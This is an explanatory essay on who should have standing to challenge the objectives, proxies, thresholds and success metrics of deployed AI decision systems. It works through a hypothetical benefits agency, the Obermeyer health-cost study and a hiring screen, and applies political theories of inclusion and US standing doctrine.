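# Who should have standing to contest the objectives of a deployed AI system

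## What does it mean to contest an AI system's objective?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces predictions, scores, recommendations or decisions. Banks use such systems to screen loan applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and public agencies to choose which claims to inspect. The organisation that puts a system to use is its *deployer*, whether or not it wrote the software. A system's *objective* is what its deployer and developers want it to achieve, from the purpose they announce to the quantity the software predicts or maximises.

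To *contest* an objective is to challenge the choice of that objective before a body that must hear and answer the challenge, such as a court, a regulator, a tribunal or a review board inside the organisation. *Standing* is a recognised entitlement to bring such a challenge. The term is familiar from court procedure, where a judge can reject a claim because the wrong person brought it, but regulators and company complaints panels must also decide whose challenges to hear. An *affected party* is a person or group whose interests are changed by the system's use, whether or not the system makes a decision about them.

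Most of the rights people now hold are narrower than a right to contest a system's objective. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, lets a person contest certain decisions that a machine has made about them without human involvement. That right applies to the decision and not to the objective the machine was pursuing. Much of the research on challenging AI also sets aside whether the objective was the right one.

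### The layers of an objective

A hypothetical benefits agency pays 10,000 claims a year but has the staff to check only 1,000, so it buys a system that ranks the claims for checking. The choices it faces are ordinary ones.

The system's *stated purpose* is to pay every claimant the right amount. A legislature, minister or board usually sets this layer of the objective, in terms general enough that few people object.

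Software cannot learn "the right amount" from those words. The developer needs something in past records for the model to predict, which specialists call the target variable or the label. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains that nobody can measure most social categories directly, so developers use an observable property as a *proxy*, and the two can diverge. For example, developers have inferred the risk of reoffending from a defendant's recent criminal history, which counts against people from heavily policed communities. The benefits agency has records of which past inspections found an overpayment, so the developer trains the model to predict whether an inspection would find one. The vendor often makes this choice, using whatever data the deployer has.

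Every model makes mistakes, so somebody has to weigh needless checks on honest claimants against overpayments that nobody catches. The *threshold*, the score above which the agency acts, expresses that judgement as a number. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines p as the probability that a person has the property of interest, given what the records show, and τ as a cut-off between 0 and 1. The decision maker acts when p is greater than τ. The paper calls setting τ an ethical decision because it fixes how many wrongful accusations or refusals the decision maker will accept.

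Elementary decision theory shows how the threshold depends on the trade-off. If a needless check does harm *a* and a missed overpayment does harm *b*, checking does less expected harm than not checking when p × b exceeds (1 − p) × a, or when p exceeds a / (a + b). An agency that thought a needless check four times as bad as a missed overpayment would set τ at 0.8, and one that thought them equally bad would set it at 0.5. An agency can also skip this calculation. If it has staff for 1,000 checks, it may simply check the 1,000 highest-scoring cases, so that its staffing budget sets the trade-off without anyone having to defend it.

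Once the system is running, managers judge it by a *success metric*, in this case the money it recovers. This metric can influence the other layers, because a developer who knows the client will use it has a strong incentive to train the model to score well on it.

| Layer | In the invented agency | Who usually chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Pay every claimant the right amount | Legislature, minister or board |
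| Quantity predicted, and its proxy | Chance that a check will find an overpayment | Developer or vendor, using the deployer's data |
| Trade-off between errors | A needless check matters little beside a missed overpayment | The deployer, often without saying so |
| Threshold | The 1,000 highest scores | The deployer's managers, within a budget |
| Success metric | Money recovered | Senior management, a funder or the vendor's contract |

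The lower layers look technical, which affects who gets to see them. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two Means to an End Goal* that choices about input features and data types amount to policy decisions, yet public bodies hand these choices to outside developers, where they are not open to public deliberation.

What a challenger can argue also depends on which layer of the objective they contest. Someone who argues that money recovered is a poor measure of correct payment can cite the agency's own stated purpose. Objecting to the purpose itself is usually harder, because the challenger needs grounds from outside the agency, in a statute, a constitutional right or a moral principle.

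### Why appeals against single decisions stop short

Suppose that 500 of the agency's 10,000 claims are overpaid and 500 are underpaid. Managers score the system on money recovered, so the agency uses all 1,000 checks to look for overpayments. Only 500 overpayments exist, so at least 500 checks must be of people who owe nothing. In the worst case, the agency wrongly demands repayment from all of these people. Suppose they all appeal and win. The agency clears them one at a time, and the next year it ranks its claims the same way.

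The 500 underpaid claimants are in an even worse position. Finding an underpayment costs the agency money, so it has zero or negative value on the agency's chosen metric. The agency doesn't look for the money they are missing or send them a letter, so they have no decision to appeal. Greater accuracy would not help them either, because a perfect predictor of overpayment would find all 500 overpaid claims and none of the underpaid ones. If the agency counted errors corrected in either direction, the same 1,000 checks could find 1,000 errors.

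Something close to this happened in Australia, where the government ran an automated system, later known as robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and raised debts against recipients. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, recount that people could appeal to the administrative appeals tribunal, and that the system kept running even after the tribunal overturned debts because of systemic problems. The government conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action. The parallel with the invented agency is not exact, because the main legal flaw was in who had to prove the debt, not in the choice of what to predict. But successful individual appeals did not change the design, and many recipients never contested their notices. Lyons and colleagues also cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments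 used their appeals processes as a reason to resist wider reform.

A defender of appeals can reply that they inform the people who set policy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes supporting this with petitions for amendment, periodic reviews of recurring issues, and public statements on how appeals have changed policy. In the invented agency, reviewers would probably notice 500 successful appeals a year, and managers might then raise the threshold. Reviewers would be much less likely to notice the underpaid, who file no appeals. A petition could raise their case if the agency accepted petitions from people who had received no decision.

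### A mistaken proxy: health cost and health need

A proxy can go wrong even when the system built on it performs as its makers intended, as a past case from American health care shows. Large health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product from a class of tools that, by industry estimates, scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the inputs, predictions, quantity predicted and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

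The software's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical spending over the year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5 per cent with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Race was not among the inputs. Yet at the 97th percentile, where the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average against 3.8 for White patients, or 26.3 per cent more. This happened because spending depends on the care patients receive as well as the care they need. At the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, for reasons that probably include poorer access and lower trust in the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White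 patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

To isolate the effect of the proxy, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only the label, the outcome each model was trained to predict. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group. When it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year, they made up 26.7 per cent. The illness model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model's group. The researchers call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in building a prediction algorithm.

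The study also tested case-by-case human review. For patients above the 55th percentile, doctors received background information and decided whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance, while choosing the sickest patients in each band would have given 26.9 per cent. Even with medical records available, the doctors corrected very little of the racial disparity the label had produced.

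Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. They also note that the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. By that industry measure, a product that predicted illness would have scored worse, even if it served the stated purpose better.

Fixing the bias depended on the manufacturer's cooperation. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. A patient could hardly have started this process. If she had asked for a review of her score,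 an honest reviewer would have found that it predicted her spending about as well as anyone else's.

### Recourse, explanation and consultation

Three related ideas are often mistaken for contesting. *Recourse* means changing one's own inputs to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the decision was valid and offers a path to a different one, whereas contesting starts from the suspicion that the decision was wrong. Recourse therefore leaves the objective unchallenged. The benefits agency might tell claimants that filing payslips every month will lower their scores, and that advice could be useful to them, but the agency would still use every check to look for overpayments.

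*Explanation* supplies reasons, which a challenger usually needs. But most technical explanations describe how a result came about. Schmude and colleagues distinguish these descriptive explanations from normative ones, which justify the rules behind a decision and the use of the system itself. A claimant who learns that her irregular earnings raised her score still does not know why the agency ignores underpayment. Legal rights to explanation and review can help her find out, but they do not oblige the agency to reconsider its policy once she knows the reason for it.

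Consultation invites people to give their views but leaves the organiser free to set them aside. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contesting from participation, joint design and user feedback on this basis. It uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. People who contest a system claim the role of the forum by making explicit demands of a named organisation and expecting it to account for its conduct.

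Consultation can still matter a great deal, and three terms help to judge it. *Tokenism* is participation in which organisers listen to people who have no power over the result. *Real influence* is participation that leads organisers to decide something they would not otherwise have decided. *Capture* occurs when a process open to all serves a well-organised interest. Standing offers some protection against tokenism because it obliges somebody to reply, but it does not guarantee that the challenger wins. It also does little by itself against capture, since a trade association can use a right to challenge as readily as a group of claimants can and usually has better lawyers.

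### What research on contestable AI has covered

Researchers in computing, design and law use the term *contestable AI* for systems that stay open to human dispute and intervention throughout their lifecycle. The definition is broad, but research still concentrated on contesting a system's design or outputs, as Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) observed in *From Stem to Stern*. They urged the field to ask who and what people are contesting along the whole supply chain, from data collection to data centres. The public had already gone further than the literature. In 2020, for example, British students protested against the algorithm that set their exam grades.

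Australia's debate over contesting algorithms clearly shows the tendency to focus on individual decisions. In 2019, its government proposed that people affected by an algorithm should be able to challenge its "use or output". Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed contesting, appeal or redress. A majority described a process that follows a decision, such as an appeal, and mainly suggested using the existing channels for challenging human decisions, namely internal review, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. Some also proposed letting people challenge the algorithm's design, including its training data and decision rules, and its effects on whole groups. Deakin University thought that this might require new institutions. Most submissions came from academics and businesses, so they provide little evidence of what the people most exposed to such systems would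 ask for.

Some recent theory deliberately covers only individual decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a person might dispute a school's principle that using AI in an exam deserves punishment, or the risk of false accusation that the school accepts. They set both disputes aside because most disagreements never reach a court, and a decision maker who has broken its own principles is easier to persuade than one who must first adopt new ones. This restriction matters less where a deployer has announced a generous purpose. If a hospital claims to care about patients' need, a patient in great need could argue that it had misjudged hers, though she would still be contesting only her own case.

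Huang and Grote instead limit contestability to past decisions about one person. They place the question of whether anybody should use the model at all under "justification", where developers and authorities carry the burden of proof. They argue that ordinary people lack the statistical training to test a model's reliability, so experts should provide the public with assurance. This argument is persuasive about reliability but less so about purpose, because a model can pass a reliability test even if its label measures the wrong thing, as the health-care algorithm would have. Huang and Grote recognize this danger and call for checks that the target variable measures what it is supposed to measure, but their division of labour does not settle whether an affected person would have standing to insist on such a check.

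Pi and colleagues examined 43 actual disputes and found people contesting outputs, the design of the system, the setting in which an organisation used it, the organisation's own practices, and the underlying infrastructure. Several disputes directly challenged the system's objective. For example, critics of a system in Argentina that predicted teenage pregnancy argued that its whole formulation of the problem was an oversimplification. Disputes commonly began with one bad decision and then widened. Some organisations responded by making exceptions for individual complainants while refusing to change the system. Because the sample comes from press reports, court papers and other public records, it shows what kinds of challenge occur but not how common they are.

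People who imagine being flagged by an AI system tend to ask about their own case before they ask about the system. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They showed each of them a mock warning letter based on a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday lets. All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They asked about the system itself mainly when they imagined that they had not rented out their homes and could not easily prove it. Even then, they thought challenging the system was more feasible for a group. One participant said they would not try to discredit the AI after a single letter, but might join a consortium if others had received letters too. The study was small, and people facing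 a real penalty might behave differently.

In interviews with Schmude and colleagues, 14 specialists in AI regulation and design discussed a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. Several doubted that individual challenges could do much where the underlying policy was the problem, for instance where an agency had built a system to punish people or had aimed it disproportionately at vulnerable people. One remarked that a person who appeals is fighting for their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". The specialists considered collective challenges, such as class actions, better suited to disputing a whole system, and thought the European Union had not yet explored them far enough.

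## On what principle does someone deserve a say?

Political philosophers have argued for decades about who should take part in a collective decision, and their principles supply most of the arguments for and against letting people contest an AI system's objective. Nearly all of these philosophers were thinking about votes. A right to contest is weaker than a vote, because a challenger can demand an answer and perhaps a reversal but does not make the choice. Some of the principles therefore avoid the worst problems they face when applied to voting.

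### Everyone affected

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to the Codex of the Roman emperor Justinian, which required everyone's approval for whatever affected everyone alike. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived the principle in 1970 and thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available. Dahl also saw how widely it might extend the vote, and quoted a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in United States elections.

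In its usual form, the principle fails the underpaid claimants in the invented benefits agency, even though it seems to suit them because their income depends on what the system looks for and they have no decision to appeal. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) explains why. Suppose the agency wants to give a say to everyone affected by its choice between a system that ranks claims by the chance of an overpayment and one that ranks them by the chance of an underpayment. Choosing the overpayment model would affect overpaid claimants and the honest ones whom inspectors check by mistake, but would change nothing for the underpaid. Choosing the underpayment model would change nothing for the overpaid. The agency therefore cannot list the participants until it knows the outcome, but it needs the list to reach an outcome. If it chooses the overpayment model,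 the underpaid have no claim to a say because the agency passed them over.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, so that both groups of claimants take part. But a different list of options, such as hiring more inspectors or simplifying the claim form, would have affected other people. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". That group has no clear limit because, as Lagerspetz (2015) observes in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to any other, so everybody alive has an interest in how people spend it. Goodin accepted that, ideally, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Since no one could run such a system, Goodin's fallback was a body of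 international law that would compensate people for what others' decisions do to them.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the principle without giving everyone in the world a vote. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, includes only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. On that test, the benefits agency would have to include the underpaid, since it could look for them. It could leave out a hospital patient who might have gained from the same money, because it has no power to fund hospitals. The drawback is that existing law then determines who is included. If someone applied the test to companies, a firm with few legal limits on its conduct would owe a say to a great many people, while an agency with a narrow remit would owe one to very few.

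Goodin doubts that including too many people does any harm, because if people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on prejudice, trivial or mistaken interests, and opinions about how their neighbours should live. Even random votes rarely cancel out exactly. If a million uninterested people each vote by coin toss, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. If another 1,000 people with a real stake all vote the same way, they will still lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the larger group will lose about 42 per cent of the time.

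A right to contest avoids this problem, because a challenger adds an argument without affecting anyone else's vote. Extra challengers do take up a tribunal's time, but that is easier to manage. Goodin's circle is also less of a problem, because people usually contest an objective after it has been chosen, when those it harms can come forward, whereas officials must allot votes before the choice. Those who would have gained from a different objective are still hard to identify, but a challenger can help by naming the alternative. An underpaid claimant, for example, needs only to point out that the agency could have searched for underpayments.

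Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a way of allotting votes, but he defends a presumptive right to be heard for anyone whose life a decision significantly affects. That right might take the form of a complaint, an appeal, a lawsuit or a demand that the decision maker reconsider. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, likewise separates a right to take part from a right to have an advocate, to plead one's case or to have one's interests considered. Fung and Gray describe a still more modest use of the principle, as a "tripwire". When a decision harms people who have no influence over it, somebody should investigate, even if the remedy rests on another principle.

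None of this settles which effects matter. A new café affects the owner of the café next door, perhaps badly, without giving that owner a right to help set the new café's prices. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, raises the general objection that arguments from the principle never properly specify what is wrong with being affected. This gap is serious in disputes over AI because almost any objective helps some people at the expense of others.

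There is also an old puzzle about who gets to decide who belongs to the public. If only a properly constituted public can decide that, the process can never start. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) answer in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* that a decision can be democratic even if the rule it was made under was not chosen democratically. They imagine a monarch who, just before handing over power, imposes a fair voting rule that the people would have rejected. Decisions made under that rule would still be democratic. By the same reasoning, a legislature can write a defensible rule on standing without first consulting everyone who might one day rely on it.

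### Everyone subject to the rule

The *all-subjected principle* holds that the people a government rules, rather than everyone it affects, should have a say in how it rules. Lagerspetz finds it in the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. Goodin contrasts it with the all-affected principle using the example of a national fishing quota, which binds only that country's fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. One attraction of the all-subjected principle is that it avoids Goodin's circle, because a government usually knows in advance whom its laws bind.

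Two political theorists have extended the principle beyond citizenship. Nancy Fraser, in *Disputing the Subject of Justice*, notes that problems such as global warming have led many people to think in terms of "communities of risk" that include everyone potentially affected. Fraser's own test, in later work, is whether people are subject to a governance structure that sets the ground rules for their interaction, even if that structure is not a state. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, so a state owes those foreigners a part in justifying the controls.

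The main difficulty is deciding what counts as subjection. On a strict legal reading, a benefits claimant is subject to the agency, but a job applicant is not subject to an employer, since the applicant can walk away. On Fraser's broader reading, a handful of firms whose software filters most applications in an industry might well count as a structure of governance. Goodin (2024) points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that even the strict reading does not keep the number of people with a say small. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so their laws already bind people all over the world.

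### A say in proportion to the stake

Both principles so far sort people into those with a say and those without. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They measure a person's stake by how much the available options differ in serving that person's interests, understood as human flourishing and not simply as money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase a person's stake. On this view, equal votes are a special case, suitable for national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal.

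In their formal argument, Iᵢ(x) stands for how well option x serves person i, and f is a function that can give extra weight to gains for the worst off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins when its supporters have more total weight than its opponents. That happens exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all people is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)), so the winner is the option that does more good overall by that measure.

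Suppose that searching for underpayments would cost 90 taxpayers £10 each and bring 10 claimants £500 each, and that these sums measure each person's interest in the decision. The search would lose an ordinary vote by 90 to 10, but would win by 5,000 to 900 if votes were weighted by interest.

Stakes are hard to measure. Lagerspetz recalls that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid, and that defenders of such systems argued that people with more property had more at stake. Weighted voting also requires prior agreement on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much it affects them, and how to balance those interests fairly, which is mostly what people in politics argue about. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that observers often know roughly how large people's stakes are without knowing which option they prefer,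 and that the principle is a guideline rather than an exact formula. They concede that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice.

This concession creates a serious problem for AI objectives. The hospital algorithm measured patients' needs by their spending, and measuring their stakes the same way would have given sick Black patients a smaller say in correcting it. The principle is safer as a guide to procedure. Someone with a small stake might get a written answer, while someone whose livelihood is threatened might get a hearing before the system goes live.

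### Power to contest and the right to a justification

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, holds in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) that government should follow *public reasons*, the considerations that people debating together all recognise as relevant. Government can fail by overlooking a policy that those reasons support (a "false negative") or by adopting a policy that merely serves a faction (a "false positive"). Elections guard against false negatives because candidates compete to propose policies. They are poor protection against false positives, since a majority can vote for its own advantage and insiders can shape policy for theirs without being noticed. To guard against false positives, individuals need the power to challenge a decision before an impartial body, with some prospect of success.

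Pettit compares voters to a newspaper's authors and challengers to its editors. An editor sometimes rejects or amends an article, but also influences articles without changing them, because writers tone down what they expect the editor to cut. Editors can also issue guidelines in advance. A benefits agency that expected a challenge might likewise drop an indefensible proxy before launch, and claimants would gain without anyone filing a complaint.

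Pettit's approach judges a challenge mainly by its content rather than by who brings it. Anyone who believes that officials are serving a sectional interest may challenge them, but must argue from reasons that the rest of the public shares. The approach's weakness is that an editor's power is mostly negative. The agency's failure to look for underpayments is, on its face, a false negative, the kind of error Pettit leaves to elections. The underpaid would instead have to argue that searching only for overpayments favours the treasury over claimants. *Freedom and political form*, a critical study of Pettit's theory, similarly objects that the theory leaves out "the people" as a force that can transform politics. Pettit does allow that editors who negotiate changes often end up looking like co-authors. The theory concerns governments, although Cohen and Suzor have since applied it to AI companies.

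The German philosopher Rainer Forst grounds a similar demand in morality. He argues that every person has a right to a justification for the norms and institutions that govern them, and that the reasons given must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that people may not claim what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. Generality means that they may not exclude the objections of anyone affected. Suppose the benefits agency defends its model by saying that people should repay money they were never owed. An underpaid claimant can answer that the agency is keeping money it owes and declining to look for it, so the defence fails the test of reciprocity.

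Theories of this kind have trouble with the gap between imagined and actual agreement. Jürgen Habermas, who influenced Forst, proposed that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. Lagerspetz notes that this condition can be met even if nobody affected has had a chance to agree or object. A deployer could hold the discussion internally and report that everyone would have agreed. Forst tries to prevent this by arguing that justice first requires real institutions of justification, where people can question the reasons they are given. But when the parties disagree, someone must still judge whether a reason is good enough, and the right to a justification does not specify who.

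### The case against wide standing

A minister who won an election promising to cut benefit fraud can fairly ask why a tribunal should hear complaints about the purpose of a fraud detector. Voters had a chance to judge that purpose, but not the proxy, the threshold or the success metric, which a vendor may have chosen after the election. A challenger who argues that the agency's model does not serve its announced purpose is therefore asking officials to do what they were elected to do. Challenges to the purpose itself are more troubling for democracy, and the best answer to the minister is Pettit's point that winning an election does not prove that a policy serves anyone besides the winners. The government can still keep the purpose if it defends it in public.

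This answer leaves two versions of the worry unresolved. The first is gridlock. Pettit argues in *Dispersing Power within the State* that this objection fails, but the risk grows with the number of bodies that can halt a system, and much less with the number of people who can ask for reasons. The second concerns self-government. According to Fung and Gray, Stilz fears that giving affected outsiders influence would undermine groups whose members share values and priorities and govern themselves by them. That is a good argument against giving outsiders votes, but a weaker one against letting them make a case that the group may reject with reasons.

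Private owners can argue instead that a company's aims are its own business, and that people who dislike them can shop or work elsewhere. Stilz adds that churches, universities and corporations can govern themselves legitimately without being democratic. Even Goodin would not let everyone affected decide the internal operations of a firm. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the freedom to leave is an adequate substitute for a voice only in large, anonymous groups where people's interests are simple enough to express by leaving. Quitting a job is often expensive, and poverty pushes people into bad jobs. Fung and Gray summarise the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power. For example, a cook may need a job at a restaurant chain to pay the rent, while the chain can manage without one more cook.

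The reply is stronger for systems that people never chose to join. If a tenant-screening product marks someone as a risk, that person has no contract with its maker to cancel. Owners' authority still justifies letting them make the final choice of objectives, within the law, and this is compatible with giving the people affected a right to be heard.

Experts have the most plausible claim to authority over metrics, and Huang and Grote's proposal that specialists vouch for models on the public's behalf rests on that claim. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that experts are better at telling whether a given means will achieve a given goal, but deny that this gives them any special grasp of other people's interests or any inclination to advance them. Experts should therefore gain influence by persuading those who hold power, without receiving extra formal power.

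Fung and Gray take an example from a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich. The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million to support HIV and AIDS treatment in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics argue that the foundation's higher pay had drawn doctors and other health workers away from primary care, though the cause is open to dispute. The programme succeeded on the measure the experts had chosen, but pregnant women in Botswana had little opportunity to object that the measure left them out.

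A further objection comes from Joseph Carens, who argues about immigration that the important questions concern what the decisions should be, not who takes part in them. Stilz notes that a minority with votes, such as the Navajo within the United States, can still be outvoted and would do better with firm rights. Rights do protect people more reliably than consultation, but someone has to be entitled to invoke them, and a challenger with a sound argument can win without a majority.

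### People who cannot speak for themselves

Children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and future generations have interests in what AI systems pursue, but cannot bring a challenge. *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), an article by the law professor Christopher Stone, offers a model. It proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and other natural objects. A person who thought a river was in danger would ask a court to appoint a guardian for it, much as courts already did for people unable to manage their affairs. The guardian could sue in the river's name, the court would count the injury to the river itself, and any damages would pay for its recovery. The guardian would not need to have suffered the harm, as a person who sues usually must.

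Stone answered the complaint that nobody knows what a river wants by arguing that lawyers speak for corporations and governments all the time, and that it is fairly clear a lawn needs water when it turns brown.

A guardian must know the ward's interests and be willing to act on them. Goodin thinks both conditions hold tolerably well for young children, whose parents know and love them, but fail for people in the distant future. With a new generation every 30 years and two children per person, someone alive today would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years on. (Goodin's text gives 256, which is the figure for the eighth.) Nobody can feel a parent's concern for each of them. Goodin therefore prefers a public office, a Commissioner for the Future, with power to complain when the state breaches duties set out in legislation. Because those duties would be clearly listed, the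 commissioner could do the job without a personal bond with the unborn.

Lagerspetz objects that future people cannot authorise anyone to act for them, so speaking for them is not a form of participation. Doing so may still lead to morally better decisions, and that is most of what matters for a right to contest, since the body hearing the challenge can judge a guardian's argument on its merits.

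Choosing the guardian is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give an incompetent person's share of power to whoever is most likely to judge that person's interests correctly, and that trustee may differ between spheres. Parents are well placed to judge their own child's short-term needs, but less able to judge the long-term political interests of children in general. If software allots places at popular schools, a parent whose child benefits from its objective would be a poor guardian for the children it keeps out, and appointing a guardian whom the school authority picked and paid could be criticized as tokenism.

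### One hiring screen, seven groups

A hypothetical employer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. It buys software that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of staying for two years. The vendor derived this proxy for being a good employee from past staff records. Managers interview the top 100 applicants and judge the software by staff turnover. People who have taken time out of work to care for relatives score badly, and some of them stop applying when they hear about this.

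The table applies each principle to a challenge to that objective. It uses the narrower version of the all-affected principle, which covers only foreseeable effects, and extends Pettit's theory from governments to firms.

| Group | All-affected | All-subjected | Share by stake | Pettit | Forst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | Yes | Only if control over access to work counts as rule | Large for those with few other options | Yes | Yes |
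| People deterred from applying | Yes, but hard to identify | Doubtful | Similar, but hard to measure | Yes | Yes |
| Current staff | Yes, if it changes their work or prospects | Yes, as people under the employer's direction | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Rival firms | Yes, if losing candidates counts | No | Small | Only with a reason the public shares | Weak claim |
| Vendor | Yes, through lost sales | No, only a party to a contract | Small | Only with a reason the public shares | Weak claim |
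| Shareholders | Yes, through profits | No | Small for most | Little need, as they elect the board | Yes, but profit alone is no answer to applicants |
| Taxpayers | Barely, through the cost of benefits | Not to the employer | Very small | Through the law on hiring | Through the law on hiring |

Rejected applicants have the best claim overall, but under the strict all-subjected principle current staff would come ahead of them, because staff take the employer's orders every day and applicants have only filled in a form. A works council or union might then be a good challenger, although its members already have jobs and may like an objective that favours people who resemble them.

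Rival firms and the vendor have a claim under the all-affected principle but a much weaker one under the others. They are also the parties most likely to have lawyers, so giving standing to anyone with a foreseeable financial loss would invite capture. Pettit's requirement that challengers argue from public reasons would limit the grounds they could use without barring them by name. A rival could still raise the treatment of carers if it had evidence.

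How much say shareholders deserve depends on what counts as a stake. Company law commonly gives them votes in proportion to their shares, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite as an example of proportionality. But those votes are proportional only to money invested. If flourishing is the measure, an investor with a small holding in the employer has far less at stake than an applicant who has been out of work for a year.

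How much an applicant has at stake also depends on whom they can challenge. Suppose a different objective would raise a carer's chance of an offer from one employer from zero to 2 per cent, which is a small stake. If 50 employers use the same product and otherwise decide independently, the carer's chance of at least one offer rises from zero to about 64 per cent. The carer therefore has a much larger stake in the vendor's choice of proxy than in any single employer's use of it, and letting applicants challenge only one employer at a time would understate that stake.

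The principles differ most over people who were deterred from applying. Forst's principle and the all-affected principle give them the same kind of claim as rejected applicants, but on a strict reading of the subjection principle they have none, because they never came under the employer's authority. They are also the least able to prove their case, because no record shows that they would have applied. The more the screen's reputation discourages people from applying, the fewer rejections there will be for anyone to complain about.

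## Who can take an AI system's purpose to court?

Under some of the principles above, a carer who stops applying for jobs because a hiring screen marks carers down has as good a claim to be heard as an applicant the employer rejected. Most courts would treat the two very differently. Before judges consider whether a policy is lawful, they check that the person suing is closely enough connected to it, using rules that developed around individual injuries and individual rights. Those rules exclude many of the people a badly chosen objective harms. Some countries relax them by letting associations sue on other people's behalf.

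### Injury, cause and remedy in US federal courts

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court spelled out what that requires in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). An environmental group had challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad threatened endangered species. Two of its members had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and hoped to return some day. The Court held that a claimant must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete and personal injury, that the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and that a ruling in the claimant's favour must be likely to remedy it. The group lacked standing because its members' hope of returning did not show that they were about to be injured.

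The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue over a violation, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could not remove the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury. An American law that gave everyone a right to challenge AI objectives in federal court would face the same limit.

In the invented benefits agency, a claimant whom inspectors wrongly order to repay money passes all three tests. An underpaid claimant has also lost money, but the ranking system did not cause the underpayment, and a ruling that stopped its use would not make anyone look for what she is owed. Under *Lujan*, standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish when the government is acting on somebody else, and people left out of an objective are nearly always in that position. The underpaid claimant could sue for her arrears if she found out about them, but that would not change the objective.

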